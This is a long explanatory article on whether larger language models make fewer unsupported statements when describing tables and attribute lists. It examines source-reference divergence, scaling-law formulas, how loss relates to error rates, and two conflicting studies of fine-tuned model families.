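# Do larger language models make fewer factual errors when turning data into text?

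## What counts as an unsupported statement when a model describes data?

Data-to-text generation is the automatic production of prose from structured input, such as a table, a database record or a set of linked facts. It is used for weather forecasts, sports reports and replies in dialogue systems, and some researchers have applied it to medical diagnostic reports. Early systems followed rules written by experts. Most recent ones use large language models, neural networks that build a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by estimating which token is likely to come next. These models write fluently, but they also produce statements that the input doesn't support, which many papers call hallucinations. Developers have made language models steadily larger, and larger models do better at a wide range of language tasks. It is less clear that increasing their size also solves the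 problem of unsupported statements.

Researchers call the structured input the source. In the datasets they use for training and testing, each source comes with a reference text, a description that a person wrote. The source is usually a table, a graph or a list of attributes with their values. Mahapatra and Garain (2024), in *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation*, print a table row from the squad list of the rugby club Bath, with the player Jack Wilson, the position wing and the union New Zealand. One model turned this row into "jack wilson was from new zealand". A graph is written as triples of subject, predicate and object, so (Danube, flows through, Vienna) becomes "The Danube flows through Vienna". From the attribute list name[Alimentum], area[riverside], familyFriendly[yes] and near[Burger King], a system should produce a sentence about a child-friendly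 place by the river, close to Burger King.

The three forms differ less than they seem to. *TabGenie* (Kasner, Garanina and colleagues, 2023), a toolkit for turning data into text, stores all of them as tables, with one row for each triple or attribute. A language model receives each form as a single line of text.

### One restaurant, described well and badly

E2E, a widely used dataset about restaurants, contains this source: name, The Vaults; type, pub; food, French; price range, less than £20; area, city centre; family-friendly, yes. A model might give any of these four descriptions.

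| Description | Relation to the source | Unsupported statement? |
|---|---|---|
| The Vaults is a family-friendly pub in the city centre. It serves French food for under £20. | Matches all six attributes | No |
| The Vaults is a family-friendly pub on the riverside. It serves French food for under £20. | Contradicts the area | Yes |
| The Vaults is a family-friendly pub in the city centre, near Raja Cuisine. It serves French food for under £20. | Adds a landmark | Yes |
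| The Vaults is a pub in the city centre. It serves French food for under £20. | Omits that it is family-friendly | No |

An unsupported statement either contradicts the source or adds something to it. Mahapatra and Garain call these "incorrect" and "irrelevant" facts. The second term is slightly misleading, since a nearby landmark may be highly relevant to a diner, but mentioning it is still unsupported if the source does not contain it.

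Omitting an attribute is a different fault from making an unsupported statement. The data card for E2E from GEM, a collection of benchmarks for text generation, defines the task as writing a text from "all and only the attributes" in the input, which rules out both. Some measures combine them. *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser, 2019) uses the slot error rate, which is the number of added, missing and wrong values divided by the number of attributes in the source. Each of the three faulty descriptions above has one error in six attributes, or about 17%, although the last contains nothing unsupported. A model can also avoid unsupported statements by writing less, so a low count of them does not by itself make a good description.

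It is not always clear whether a statement is unsupported. In Mahapatra and Garain's case study, one model described The Vaults as a "French pub". They mark this as a mistake because in the source, "French" describes the food, not the pub, but other readers would accept it. An omission can also make a statement unsupported when the missing words limit a claim. In another of their examples, a table on the history of the Jews in Malaysia lists 14 males, 9 females, 5 boys and 4 girls for 1881. One model wrote that there were 14 males and 9 females in Malaysia in that year. Mahapatra and Garain treat this as incomplete, but leaving out "Jews" makes it a claim about the whole country, which the table does not support.

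### When the reference text departs from the source

The landmark in the third description comes from the dataset. The reference text for The Vaults begins "Near Raja Cuisine, in the city centre is a pub offering French food", but Raja Cuisine does not appear in the source that Mahapatra and Garain print beside it. When a reference text includes facts that are not in the source, or omits facts that are, the mismatch is called source-reference divergence.

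Reference texts often contain statements that the data doesn't support. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, found that 62% of the reference texts in WikiBio, an automatically built dataset of Wikipedia biographies, mention information missing from the table. Descriptions written specifically for a dataset also differ from the data. Novikova, Dušek and Rieser (2017), in *The E2E Dataset*, asked crowd workers to describe restaurants and allowed them to skip details that seemed unimportant. In a random sample of 50 pairs of data and text, 18% of the texts added information and 22% left some out. Many of these differences were trivial, such as the presence or absence of the word "restaurant", but others were invented details. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks*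 (2026) shows an E2E example in which the data describes The Cambridge Blue as a cheap pub with English food, but the reference text mentions Tuscan beef for £10.50.

Divergence matters because models learn from it. During training, a model estimates the probability of each token in the reference text, given the source and the preceding tokens. Training then adjusts the model to reduce its loss, the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. (This loss falls as a power law as models grow.) To lower the loss on the pair for The Vaults, training has to make "Near Raja Cuisine" more probable after a source that lists no landmark. Nothing in the source predicts that name, so across many such pairs the model can learn only that restaurant descriptions often mention a landmark, whether or not the source has one. A model that has learned this pattern may add a landmark to the next restaurant's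 description too. Reference texts that skip attributes likewise teach a model to skip them.

The best direct test in this literature gives stronger evidence that noisy training pairs teach a model to omit facts than that they teach it to add them. Dušek and colleagues cleaned E2E by rewriting the attribute lists to match the human texts, which they left unchanged. They then trained TGen, a small neural generator that predates large language models, on both versions. On the original test set, cleaning cut TGen's slot error rate from 15.94% to 0.97%. With an extra step that picks the candidate text closest to the source, the rate fell from 4.27% to 0.12%, a cut of 97%. So noisy pairs clearly can teach a model to make errors. But of the original 15.94 percentage points, 15.77 were missing facts and only 0.06 were added ones. Correcting only the pairs with missing facts lowered the rate to 2.61%,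 while correcting only those with added facts left it at 13.09%. A second system, SC-LSTM, added facts more often, and its rate of additions rose from 2.79% to 3.85% after cleaning.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) says only that noisy or contradictory training data "may contribute" to unsupported text from large language models. None of the four models in the case study on The Vaults mentioned Raja Cuisine.

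Divergence also complicates testing. In the Malaysian example, the reference text gives the year as 1988, but the table gives it as 1881. All four models wrote 1881. An evaluator who checks their sentences against the table will mark the year correct, while one who checks them against the reference text will mark it wrong. Automatic consistency scores, which estimate how well a text agrees with another text or with data, also depend on which source the output is compared with.

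### Support, truth and recall

A statement can be true even if the data doesn't support it. Dhingra and colleagues give the example of a table about the musician Michael Dahlquist, which lists his birth in Seattle, his death and his work as a drummer. The reference text adds that he played in the Seattle band Silkworm, which is true but can't be inferred from the table. Dhingra and colleagues told people comparing descriptions for faithfulness to count such additions as negative, "even if it is true/valuable information". By this standard, a sentence that describes Dahlquist as a drummer from Seattle is supported. A sentence that places him in Silkworm and one that places him in the Grateful Dead are both unsupported, though only the second is false.

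A statement can also be supported but false, as when a description repeats a wrong price from a restaurant's record. In E2E, the question of truth doesn't arise because, according to GEM, software generated the sources at random from lists of permitted values. The description of The Vaults, for example, doesn't refer to a real pub.

Both ideas differ from factual recall, in which a model answers from its training without a source. "Which band did Michael Dahlquist play in?" tests recall, while "Describe this table" tests whether the model adds anything the table doesn't support. Being good at recall may not help a model describe a table, and could even hurt. A model that remembers that Dahlquist played in Silkworm might add that fact when the table doesn't mention it. There is some evidence of similar interference in a related task, judging whether a passage supports a claim. *Understanding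 Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites work from 2023 in which models relied on whether the claim was attested in their training data instead of on the passage. So even if larger models know more facts, they may not describe data more faithfully.

### Models, training and test data

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. To isolate the effect of size, researchers compare models within a family, which come from one developer in several sizes and share a similar design and training recipe. The families that matter most in these studies are T5 and BART, with versions from 139 million to 738 million parameters, and OPT, BLOOM, Llama 2 and Pythia, which reach 7 to 13 billion. All of them appeared between 2019 and 2023 and are far weaker than the leading models of 2026, but anyone can download and train them. Pythia is especially useful for isolating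 the effect of size because its eight models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, were trained on the same data in the same order.

These models begin as general text predictors and learn to describe data through fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, which takes a lot of memory when there are billions of them. QLoRA needs less memory. It compresses the original parameters, typically to 4 bits each, and keeps them fixed. For a parameter matrix W with d rows and k columns, it adds two smaller matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by k), and the model computes with W + BA. Training changes only A and B. Mahapatra, Roy and Garain (2025), in *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size*, set r to 16. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million,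 or less than 1%.

In a July 2024 study of model size, Mahapatra and Garain fully fine-tuned T5 and BART but used QLoRA for OPT, BLOOM and Llama 2, so a comparison of T5 with Llama 2 in that study reflects the training method as well as size. Later that year, they used QLoRA for all five model families in *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* (Mahapatra and Garain, 2024).

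A fine-tuned model outputs probabilities for the next token, and a decoding rule uses them to produce text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search extends several partial texts in parallel and returns the most probable one overall. Top-k sampling draws at random from the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, often 0.95. Suppose a model has written "The Vaults is a pub in the" and gives "city" a probability of 0.90 and "riverside" 0.06. Greedy decoding always writes "city". Nucleus sampling at 0.95 keeps both words and writes "riverside" about once in sixteen tries. The same model can therefore make more or fewer errors depending on the decoding rule. The July 2024 study used beam search, and the November one used nucleus sampling. The 2025 study tried all four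 rules and used nucleus sampling for its main results.

The three studies share five datasets.

| Dataset | Form of the source | Subject | Source-text pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2E | Attribute-value pairs | Restaurants | 36,856 |
| ViGGo | Attribute-value pairs | Video games | 6,900 |
| WebNLG | Graph triples | Six domains, mainly from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia | 38,872 |
| DART | Graph triples | Many subjects, gathered from earlier datasets | 70,524 |
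| WikiTableText | Tables | Many subjects, from Wikipedia tables | 13,318 |

The reference texts have average lengths between 14 and 22 tokens, so the results concern descriptions of a sentence or two, not long reports.

The figure for E2E equals the sum of the training, development and test sets that Kasner and colleagues list for the cleaned version, so the studies very probably used that version and not the noisier original. GEM estimates that about 20% of the cleaned pairs may still be misaligned, against 40% before cleaning. The Vaults example may be one of them. Elsewhere E2E gives the landmark's name as "Raja Indian Cuisine", so a cleaning script that searched for those exact words would have missed "Raja Cuisine".

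## How does loss fall with model size, and must factual errors follow it?

Developers built larger models partly because loss falls so predictably with size. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When neither data nor training time held a model back, its loss L on new text followed this formula:

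L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that store the vocabulary and the token positions. The formula is a power law, so multiplying N by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same amount. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, which cuts it by about 5%. Multiplying N by ten cuts the loss by about 16%. Halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many parameters.

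By this formula, a model with 1 billion parameters has a loss of 2.38, and one with 10 billion has a loss of 1.99. Since loss is an average of negative logarithms, the models typically give the correct next token a probability of about 9% and 14%, respectively. These probabilities are low because much of ordinary text is hard to predict. Kaplan and colleagues' curve has no floor, so it falls toward zero as models grow. They knew that loss could not keep falling this way, but they saw no flattening in their data.

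Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added a floor and a term for the amount of training data. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and arrived at:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the floor, an estimate of the loss of an ideal predictor, which still could not know exactly which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. The exponent on N, 0.34, isn't comparable to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.076, because theirs applies to the whole loss, while 0.34 applies only to the second term.

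The two groups also disagreed about how much size matters. Kaplan and colleagues advised that, given ten times the computing power, a model should be 5.5 times larger and train on 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They attributed the difference partly to the earlier experiments' use of the same training schedule length for every model, which understated what shorter training could achieve. To test their advice, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained with the same computing power, on a large range of tasks. A larger model is therefore not always better unless the amount of training data is held equal.

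### What the replication changed

The constants in the 2022 formula were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. Fitting the same formula to them gave:

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

They traced the discrepancy to two causes. The program that searched for the best constants had stopped too early, which one of the original authors confirmed. The paper had also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, enough to shift the data term by about 13% for a typical training set. The early stop also explains why Hoffmann and colleagues reported such a narrow interval, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent that sets how fast model size should grow with computing power. An interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training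 runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check with a more exact reading of the charts and found an interval more than forty times as wide, centred near 0.50, which still supports increasing model size and training data together.

The correction matters considerably for how much data to use, but little for the effect of size. The exponent on N rose from 0.34 to 0.35, a change of less than its standard error of 0.02. In both versions, doubling the parameters shrinks the size term by about 21%. The table compares the refitted formula with Kaplan and colleagues' curve, assuming 300 billion training tokens, a common amount for large models before Chinchilla.

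| Parameters | Loss, Kaplan and colleagues | Loss, Besiroglu and colleagues' refit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.83 | 2.74 |
| 1 billion | 2.38 | 2.31 |
| 10 billion | 1.99 | 2.11 |
| 100 billion | 1.67 | 2.02 |

The two columns come from different texts and different ways of splitting text into tokens, so only the pattern of decline within each column is meaningful. Kaplan and colleagues' loss falls by 16% at every step. In the refit, going from 1 to 10 billion parameters cuts the size term from 0.36 to 0.16 but total loss by less than 9%. The next step cuts total loss by about 4%. With the data fixed, adding parameters can't bring the loss below about 1.95.

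The last row extrapolates beyond the models used to fit either formula. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the form with a floor describes Hoffmann and colleagues' data well, but predicts less accurately as the gap in computing power between the fitted models and the predicted ones widens.

### Why loss is not an error rate

Loss is an average over every token, and few tokens carry a fact. Suppose a 20-token description of a pub called The Vaults contains one token that decides its location, "city". If a larger model raises the probability of that token from 0.5 to 0.9, the average loss for the description falls by 0.03. If it instead makes the same improvement on ten tokens such as "the", "serves" and "and", the loss falls by 0.29, but the model is no more likely to get the location right. A model could therefore get much better at predicting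 style and still say that the pub is by the river when it is in the city.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) offers some evidence that averaging loss over tokens hides useful information. It uses a neural network to predict a model's later accuracy from the losses of individual tokens and the model's accuracy earlier in training. Over 66 tasks, the network's mean error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for fitted S-shaped curves. It is harder to say how much of that gain comes from the token losses and how much from the earlier accuracies.

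Loss is also computed from probabilities, while a reader sees only the words that the decoding rule picks. Under greedy decoding, a model that gives "city" a probability of 0.51 writes the same sentence as one that gives it 0.90, although the loss on that token falls from 0.67 to 0.11. If "riverside" is the only other option, raising the probability of "city" from 0.49 to 0.51 barely changes the loss but turns a false description into a true one. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (Yue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a correct token with a probability of 0.28 may rank first or third, depending on how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens.

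Random sampling follows the probabilities more closely. If a model draws from all its candidates, raising "city" from 0.90 to 0.92 makes a wrong location slightly less likely. Nucleus sampling reintroduces a cut-off. At a setting of 0.95, it excludes all the rivals only when "city" reaches 0.95 by itself. So the same fall in loss can leave the error rate unchanged, reduce it slightly or eliminate the error, depending on the decoding rule and where the probability started.

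In data-to-text generation, source-reference divergence further weakens the link between loss and factual errors, because a model can lower its loss by imitating details in the reference texts that the source data don't support. The scaling formulas also describe loss on general text before any fine-tuning. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books and Wikipedia too, and found that loss there fell roughly in step with loss on the training text but was higher by a constant amount. Those sources are still running prose, whereas data-to-text examples pair a list of attributes with a sentence.

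### If errors depend smoothly on loss

Suppose, despite all this, that the error rate depends only on the loss, through some smooth function g. Call the lowest loss that extra parameters can reach L₀. With the training data fixed, the loss of a model with N parameters is:

L = L₀ + A / N^α

Close to L₀, any smooth function is nearly a straight line. If the slope of g at L₀ is s, then:

error rate ≈ g(L₀) + s × (L − L₀) = g(L₀) + s × A / N^α

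The error rate therefore has a floor, g(L₀), and the part above that floor shrinks as the same power of N as the loss does. The slope affects how many errors there are to remove, but not how quickly they decrease as N grows. With the refitted exponent of 0.348, each doubling of the parameters removes 21% of the errors above the floor.

If the slope is exactly zero, errors fall faster because the next term in the expansion of g dominates. The exponent doubles to about 0.70, and each doubling of model size removes 38%. If that term is also zero, the exponent is triple its original value. The tail is still a power law as long as some later term is nonzero.

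Exponential decay is much faster than power-law decay. For example, if going from 1 billion to 2 billion parameters removes 21% of the errors above the floor, a power law leaves 42% of them at 12 billion parameters. Exponential decay leaves only 7%, because each added billion removes 21% of the errors that remain.

To get such a curve from a power law in loss, the error rate would have to depend on loss in a peculiar way. Solving the loss formula for N and putting the result into an exponential, e^(−bN), gives an error rate above the floor proportional to:

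exp(−b × (A / (L − L₀))^2.9)

This function is completely flat at L₀ (every term in its expansion there is zero), so reducing loss further near that floor would barely change errors. Mahapatra and colleagues fitted exponential decay to factual inconsistency in data-to-text generation. For their curve to hold at every model size, inconsistency would have to depend on loss in roughly this way.

That argument concerns the tail, though, and real models may be far from it. By the refitted formula, the size term falls from about 0.90 at 70 million parameters to 0.15 at 12 billion, roughly the range that Pythia covers. Over a range that wide, g need not look like a straight line, and a curve with a power-law tail could drop quickly at first and then seem to level off. The derivation rules out a smooth relation combined with exponential decay at all sizes, but it does not determine which curve will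 fit best over the sizes that researchers have tested.

### How a threshold could make errors vanish faster

Greedy decoding is one reason errors might really fall faster than loss. For example, as models grow, their probability for "city" might approach 0.70 and their probability for "riverside" 0.25. A small model may estimate these badly and rank "riverside" first. A larger model avoids the error once its estimates are accurate enough to rank "city" first. Further growth lowers the loss by bringing the probabilities closer to these values, but it doesn't change the sentence.

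Statisticians have studied this effect in classification, where a program assigns each case to a category. *From Weakly Supervised Learning to Active Learning* (2022) explains that when a program's loss falls as a power of the number of training examples, this doesn't by itself guarantee that its errors fall faster. Yet a program can sometimes learn which label is more likely far sooner than it learns how likely that label is. The strongest results require a "hard margin", which means that in every case the most likely label is more probable than any other by at least some fixed amount. *Multiclass learning with margin* (2022) proves that, under this condition, classification errors shrink exponentially for problems with many categories and for a wide range of loss functions.

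These proofs do not carry straight over to language models, even if each token is treated as a category, because the exponential decline comes from adding training examples rather than increasing model size. The proofs also concern far simpler systems. The closest thing to size appears in *Exponential Convergence Rates of Classification Errors on Learning with SGD and Random Features* (2019), which studies classifiers built from a chosen number of random components. Exponential convergence requires a certain number of components. Adding more beyond that point does not change the rate for classification errors, although the rate for the loss generally does depend on the number of components. This supports the idea that errors can stop depending on size while loss still does, but it gives no reason to expect each extra billion parameters to remove the same fraction of errors.

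The margin condition is also hard to meet. Suppose the gap between the right token and its rivals varies from fact to fact and is sometimes close to zero. If half as many facts have a gap below 0.01 as have one below 0.02, then halving the inaccuracy of a model's estimates only halves the number of wrong facts. Estimates that improve as a power law would then produce errors that fall as a power law, even though each error disappears at a threshold. Errors would fall exponentially only if nearly all the facts had a gap well above zero.

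In data-to-text generation, the right token is probably much more likely than the alternatives in some cases. When the source gives a pub's name, almost every reference text repeats it, so the model should easily rank the right token first. Whether to add a landmark that the source doesn't list is less clear, since the reference texts vary. If the model's estimate settles on the wrong choice, making the model larger won't help. With sampling, ranking the right token first isn't enough, because the model will still sometimes pick a wrong token that the sampling rule allows.

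### Evidence from the ranking of tokens

Yue and colleagues measured how often models rank the correct token first, because greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked token. They tested 24 models from four families, including Pythia and OPT, on four collections of text. The negative logarithm of this frequency fell as a power law in model size, with an exponent below 0.1. Doubling the size therefore reduces the negative logarithm by less than 7%, which is about as slow as the decline in Kaplan and colleagues' loss. When they instead measured how often the correct token ranked anywhere in the top 100, the exponent rose to nearly 0.2, but the curve was still a power law.

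Every token therefore has a threshold, yet the total still declines slowly, as one would expect if many of the gaps are small. Ordinary text often leaves a close choice between words. A writer who chose "town" might as easily have chosen "city", so no model can rank the right word first every time. In descriptions of data, the table of attributes settles many such choices in advance. Yue and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence against a general rule that thresholds produce exponential decay, but weaker evidence about descriptions of data.

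Their work also shows how a gradual decline in errors can look sudden. If a text counts as correct only when all n of its tokens are correct, and the tokens succeed independently, its chance of success is the single-token rate raised to the power n. With ten tokens that carry facts, a 90% success rate per token makes the whole description correct 35% of the time, and a 99% rate makes it correct 90% of the time. A plot of fully correct descriptions against model size would therefore rise steeply even though the tokens improved gradually. The curve flattens for the largest models. Once errors are rare, a ten-token description fails about ten times as often as a single token, and both failure rates fall as the same power of model size.

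Yan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*, split loss into a part that depends on the rank of the correct token and two parts that depend on how the model spreads its probabilities. They argued that only the ranking part follows a power law. Over 32 models, a power law accounted for 86% of the variation in the ranking part on Wikipedia text, against 84% for the total loss. On C4, a collection of web pages, the figures were 90% and 87%. These differences are small, and among the Pythia models the power law fitted the total loss better on C4. They attributed the slower fall in loss in very large models to the ranking part making up a smaller share of it, but the fits do not establish that this is the reason.

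### Predicting task performance from loss

Whether errors really do track loss is something researchers can measure, and several groups have tried, mostly with tasks that have short, checkable answers. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. They averaged the error rate over 17 tasks, such as answering questions about a passage or choosing a sensible ending for a story, and related it to loss by the formula:

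error = ε − k × exp(−γL)

For models trained on C4, the fitted values were 0.850 for ε, 2.08 for k and 0.756 for γ. The curve is exponential in loss, which is very different from exponential decay in model size. At a loss of 3, its slope is 0.16, so lowering the loss by 0.1 lowers the error rate by about 1.6 percentage points. At the fitted floor of 1.51, the slope is 0.50, and the same reduction in loss lowers the error rate by 5 points. For the other two training sets, the slope at the floor is 0.42 and 0.46. Errors in these fits therefore remain sensitive to loss near the floor, whereas exponential decay in size would require them to become insensitive. Combined with the power law for loss, the fits imply a power-law tail for errors. The floor is a long extrapolation, though, because by the same fits the largest model trained on C4 still had a loss almost 0.8 above it.

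The formula predicted average error well but often failed on single tasks. Using experiments that took a twentieth of the computing power, Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error of their 6.9-billion-parameter models to within 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.94% of the measured value, depending on the training set. Leaving one 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit raised the 0.05% figure to 10.64%. Predictions missed by 26% to 82% on HellaSwag, a story-ending task, and by 5% to 29% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions.

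In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined all 46 tasks from the same experiments and sorted them by how performance changed with loss. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or was too noisy to read. Factual accuracy in data-to-text generation is a single kind of performance, so these results for individual tasks are a better guide to it than the averages are, and it may not follow any neat curve.

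Lourie and colleagues also found that the curve for a single task can change with the experiment. They compared results on ten tasks from two projects whose models were trained on some of the same data. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, went up and down in one project and followed a clean curve in the other. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one project's results showed no trend only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A model family with five or six sizes could easily have the same problem. In another comparison, measuring loss on code instead of web text reversed which training data seemed better for a task.

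More recent work has not resolved the matter. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports an optimistic result. It models accuracy directly, without using loss, and finds that when training data grows in proportion to model size, the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple power law in training compute. At high accuracy, the negative logarithm of accuracy nearly equals the error rate, so this result also suggests that errors there fall as a power law rather than exponentially.

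*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same mix of text tend to have similar abilities at the same loss, whether they reached it through more parameters, more data or a randomly altered design. Loss and ability were related on every task it examined, but the relation varied greatly between tasks, even in direction. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) casts more doubt on the link, citing work from 2023 in which models with nearly identical losses performed quite differently.

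The closest of these experiments to data-to-text generation is on translation, where researchers also fine-tuned a model and scored the text it wrote. In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) took a 3-billion-parameter version of T5 and varied how much text they trained it on before fine-tuning. They measured its loss on the translation data and its BLEU score, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human one. When the earlier text included both languages, loss and BLEU improved together. But when the earlier text was only English and they fine-tuned the model on 42 or 210 million tokens of English-to-French translation, BLEU stopped improving at some point and sometimes got worse, while the loss kept falling along its power law. Here even loss on the task itself, a much closer measure than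 loss on general text, did not reliably track the quality of the output.

Isik and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining text, not the number of parameters, and BLEU does not check facts, so their result can't be applied directly to larger models describing tables. It does show that loss and BLEU don't always improve together in fine-tuned models, though they saw this only when the fine-tuning set was relatively small and the pretraining text was a poor match for the task. The data-to-text datasets meet the first condition, since even the largest, DART, holds only a few million tokens of reference text. It is less clear that they meet the second, because models such as Pythia and OPT are pretrained on plenty of English but probably on very few lists of attributes followed by a sentence stating exactly what the list contains.

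## Does a larger fine-tuned model of the same family make fewer errors?

Lower loss does not guarantee fewer errors, so researchers have to fine-tune models of different sizes and check their output. Mahapatra and Garain did this twice in 2024, with the same twelve models and the same five datasets, and reached opposite conclusions. In July they reported that larger models of a family tend to be less faithful to the source, and recommended smaller ones for safety-critical uses such as medical reports. In November they reported that larger models are generally more consistent with the facts. *A comprehensive study on factual consistency in LLMs for data-to-text generation* (Mahapatra and Garain, 2025) presented the November findings in a journal in September 2025, with the same conclusion.

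The twelve models are two sizes each of BART, T5 and Llama 2, and three each of OPT and BLOOM. Both studies fine-tuned for three passes through the training examples. They differed in how they fine-tuned BART and T5, in the decoding rule and, above all, in how they measured errors.

The July study used BARTScore, the average probability that a separate BART model assigns to each output token, given the source. The November study used AlignScore, SummaC-Conv, QAFactEval and NEOverlap, which mostly compare the output with the reference text. For all five scores, a higher value means a more faithful text. The table shows one score from each study on two datasets, from the smallest model of each family to the largest.

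| Family (billions of parameters) | BARTScore, E2E | BARTScore, WebNLG | AlignScore, E2E | AlignScore, WebNLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART (0.14 → 0.41) | 0.088 → 0.092 | 0.097 → 0.094 | 0.683 → 0.766 | 0.387 → 0.655 |
| T5 (0.22 → 0.75) | 0.091 → 0.093 | 0.093 → 0.095 | 0.705 → 0.765 | 0.546 → 0.721 |
| OPT (2.7 → 6.7 → 13) | 0.057 → 0.053 → 0.050 | 0.089 → 0.087 → 0.087 | 0.693 → 0.679 → 0.700 | 0.776 → 0.788 → 0.815 |
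| BLOOM (1.1 → 3 → 7) | 0.089 → 0.083 → 0.086 | 0.090 → 0.089 → 0.088 | 0.715 → 0.747 → 0.728 | 0.610 → 0.751 → 0.780 |
| Llama 2 (7 → 13) | 0.094 → 0.089 | 0.106 → 0.105 | 0.811 → 0.819 | 0.877 → 0.875 |

### The July result

The clearest decline in the July study is for OPT on E2E, where BARTScore fell from 0.057 to 0.050, or about 12%. Five families and five datasets give 25 comparisons between the smallest and largest model in a family. The largest model scored lower in 16 of them, higher in six and the same in three. Most of the declines are tiny, with ten of the 16 at 0.002 or less.

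OPT, BLOOM and Llama 2 account for 13 of the 16 declines, and among them the larger model scored higher only once, for Llama 2 on DART. In BART and T5, the two families that Mahapatra and Garain fully fine-tuned, the larger model scored higher in five of ten comparisons and lower in three. So the conclusion that size reduces faithfulness fits the three larger families fairly well, but not BART and T5.

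BARTScore was also the only one of the study's six scores on which larger models generally did worse. BLEU, which Mahapatra and Garain used to measure readability, rose in 20 of the 25 comparisons. PARENT, which Dhingra and colleagues designed for reference texts that diverge from the source, checks the output against both the source and the reference. It rose in 16 comparisons and fell in seven. PARENT also rewards a text for covering more of the content, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean fewer unsupported statements. But because PARENT, like BARTScore, takes the source into account, its results make the July conclusion look less secure.

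### The November result

In the November study, the largest model beat the smallest in 90 of 100 comparisons across the four scores. All ten declines were in OPT and Llama 2. The gains were biggest for BART and T5. On WebNLG, AlignScore rose from 0.546 to 0.721 for T5 and from 0.387 to 0.655 for BART.

To compare families whose sizes differ greatly, Mahapatra and Garain calculated an average rate of change on a log scale. If the smallest model has m₁ parameters and a score of f₁, and the largest has m₂ parameters and a score of f₂, the rate is:

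rate = log(f₂ / f₁) / log(m₂ / m₁)

For T5 on WebNLG, the score ratio is 0.7207 / 0.5457 = 1.32 and the size ratio is 0.75 / 0.22 = 3.41. The rate is the ratio of their natural logarithms, 0.278 / 1.226, or about 0.23. It is the exponent of the power law that passes through the two points, so each doubling of size multiplies the score by 2^0.23, an increase of about 17%. On the same dataset, the rate is 0.49 for BART, 0.13 for BLOOM, 0.03 for OPT and very slightly negative for Llama 2.

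The formula uses only the smallest and largest models in a family, so it can miss changes between them. On E2E, OPT's AlignScore fell from 0.693 to 0.679 and then rose to 0.700, although its rate of 0.006 suggests almost no change. SummaC-Conv and NEOverlap were also lowest for the middle model, whereas QAFactEval was highest. BLOOM's middle model did best in its family on E2E. AlignScore rose at both steps in only six of the ten cases where a family has three sizes.

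On WebNLG, T5's AlignScore rose by 0.175 while Llama 2's fell by 0.002. Mahapatra and Garain suggest that Llama 2's gains look small because of the log scale, which emphasises relative improvement, but that can't explain a contrast already present in the raw scores. Measuring the gain per added parameter would make the contrast even larger, since T5-large has only about half a billion more parameters than T5-base.

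More likely, Llama 2 had less room to improve, because its smaller model already scored 0.877 on WebNLG. On WikiTableText, where that model scored only 0.591, the rates are closer, at about 0.05 for Llama 2 and 0.09 for T5. ViGGo fits this pattern less well. Llama 2's smaller model scored 0.680 there, which also left plenty of room to improve, yet Llama 2's rate was 0.07 against 0.26 for T5. Two sizes that differ by a factor of about two are also limited evidence about a model family.

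Mahapatra and Garain call all the results in both studies statistically significant, based on tests that compared each model with the best one in its family. This can't be true of every comparison, because some models in the same family have identical scores. In the November study, for example, the two larger BLOOM models both had a NEOverlap score of 0.9200 on ViGGo. Differences in the third decimal place, such as Llama 2's on WebNLG, are best treated as no change.

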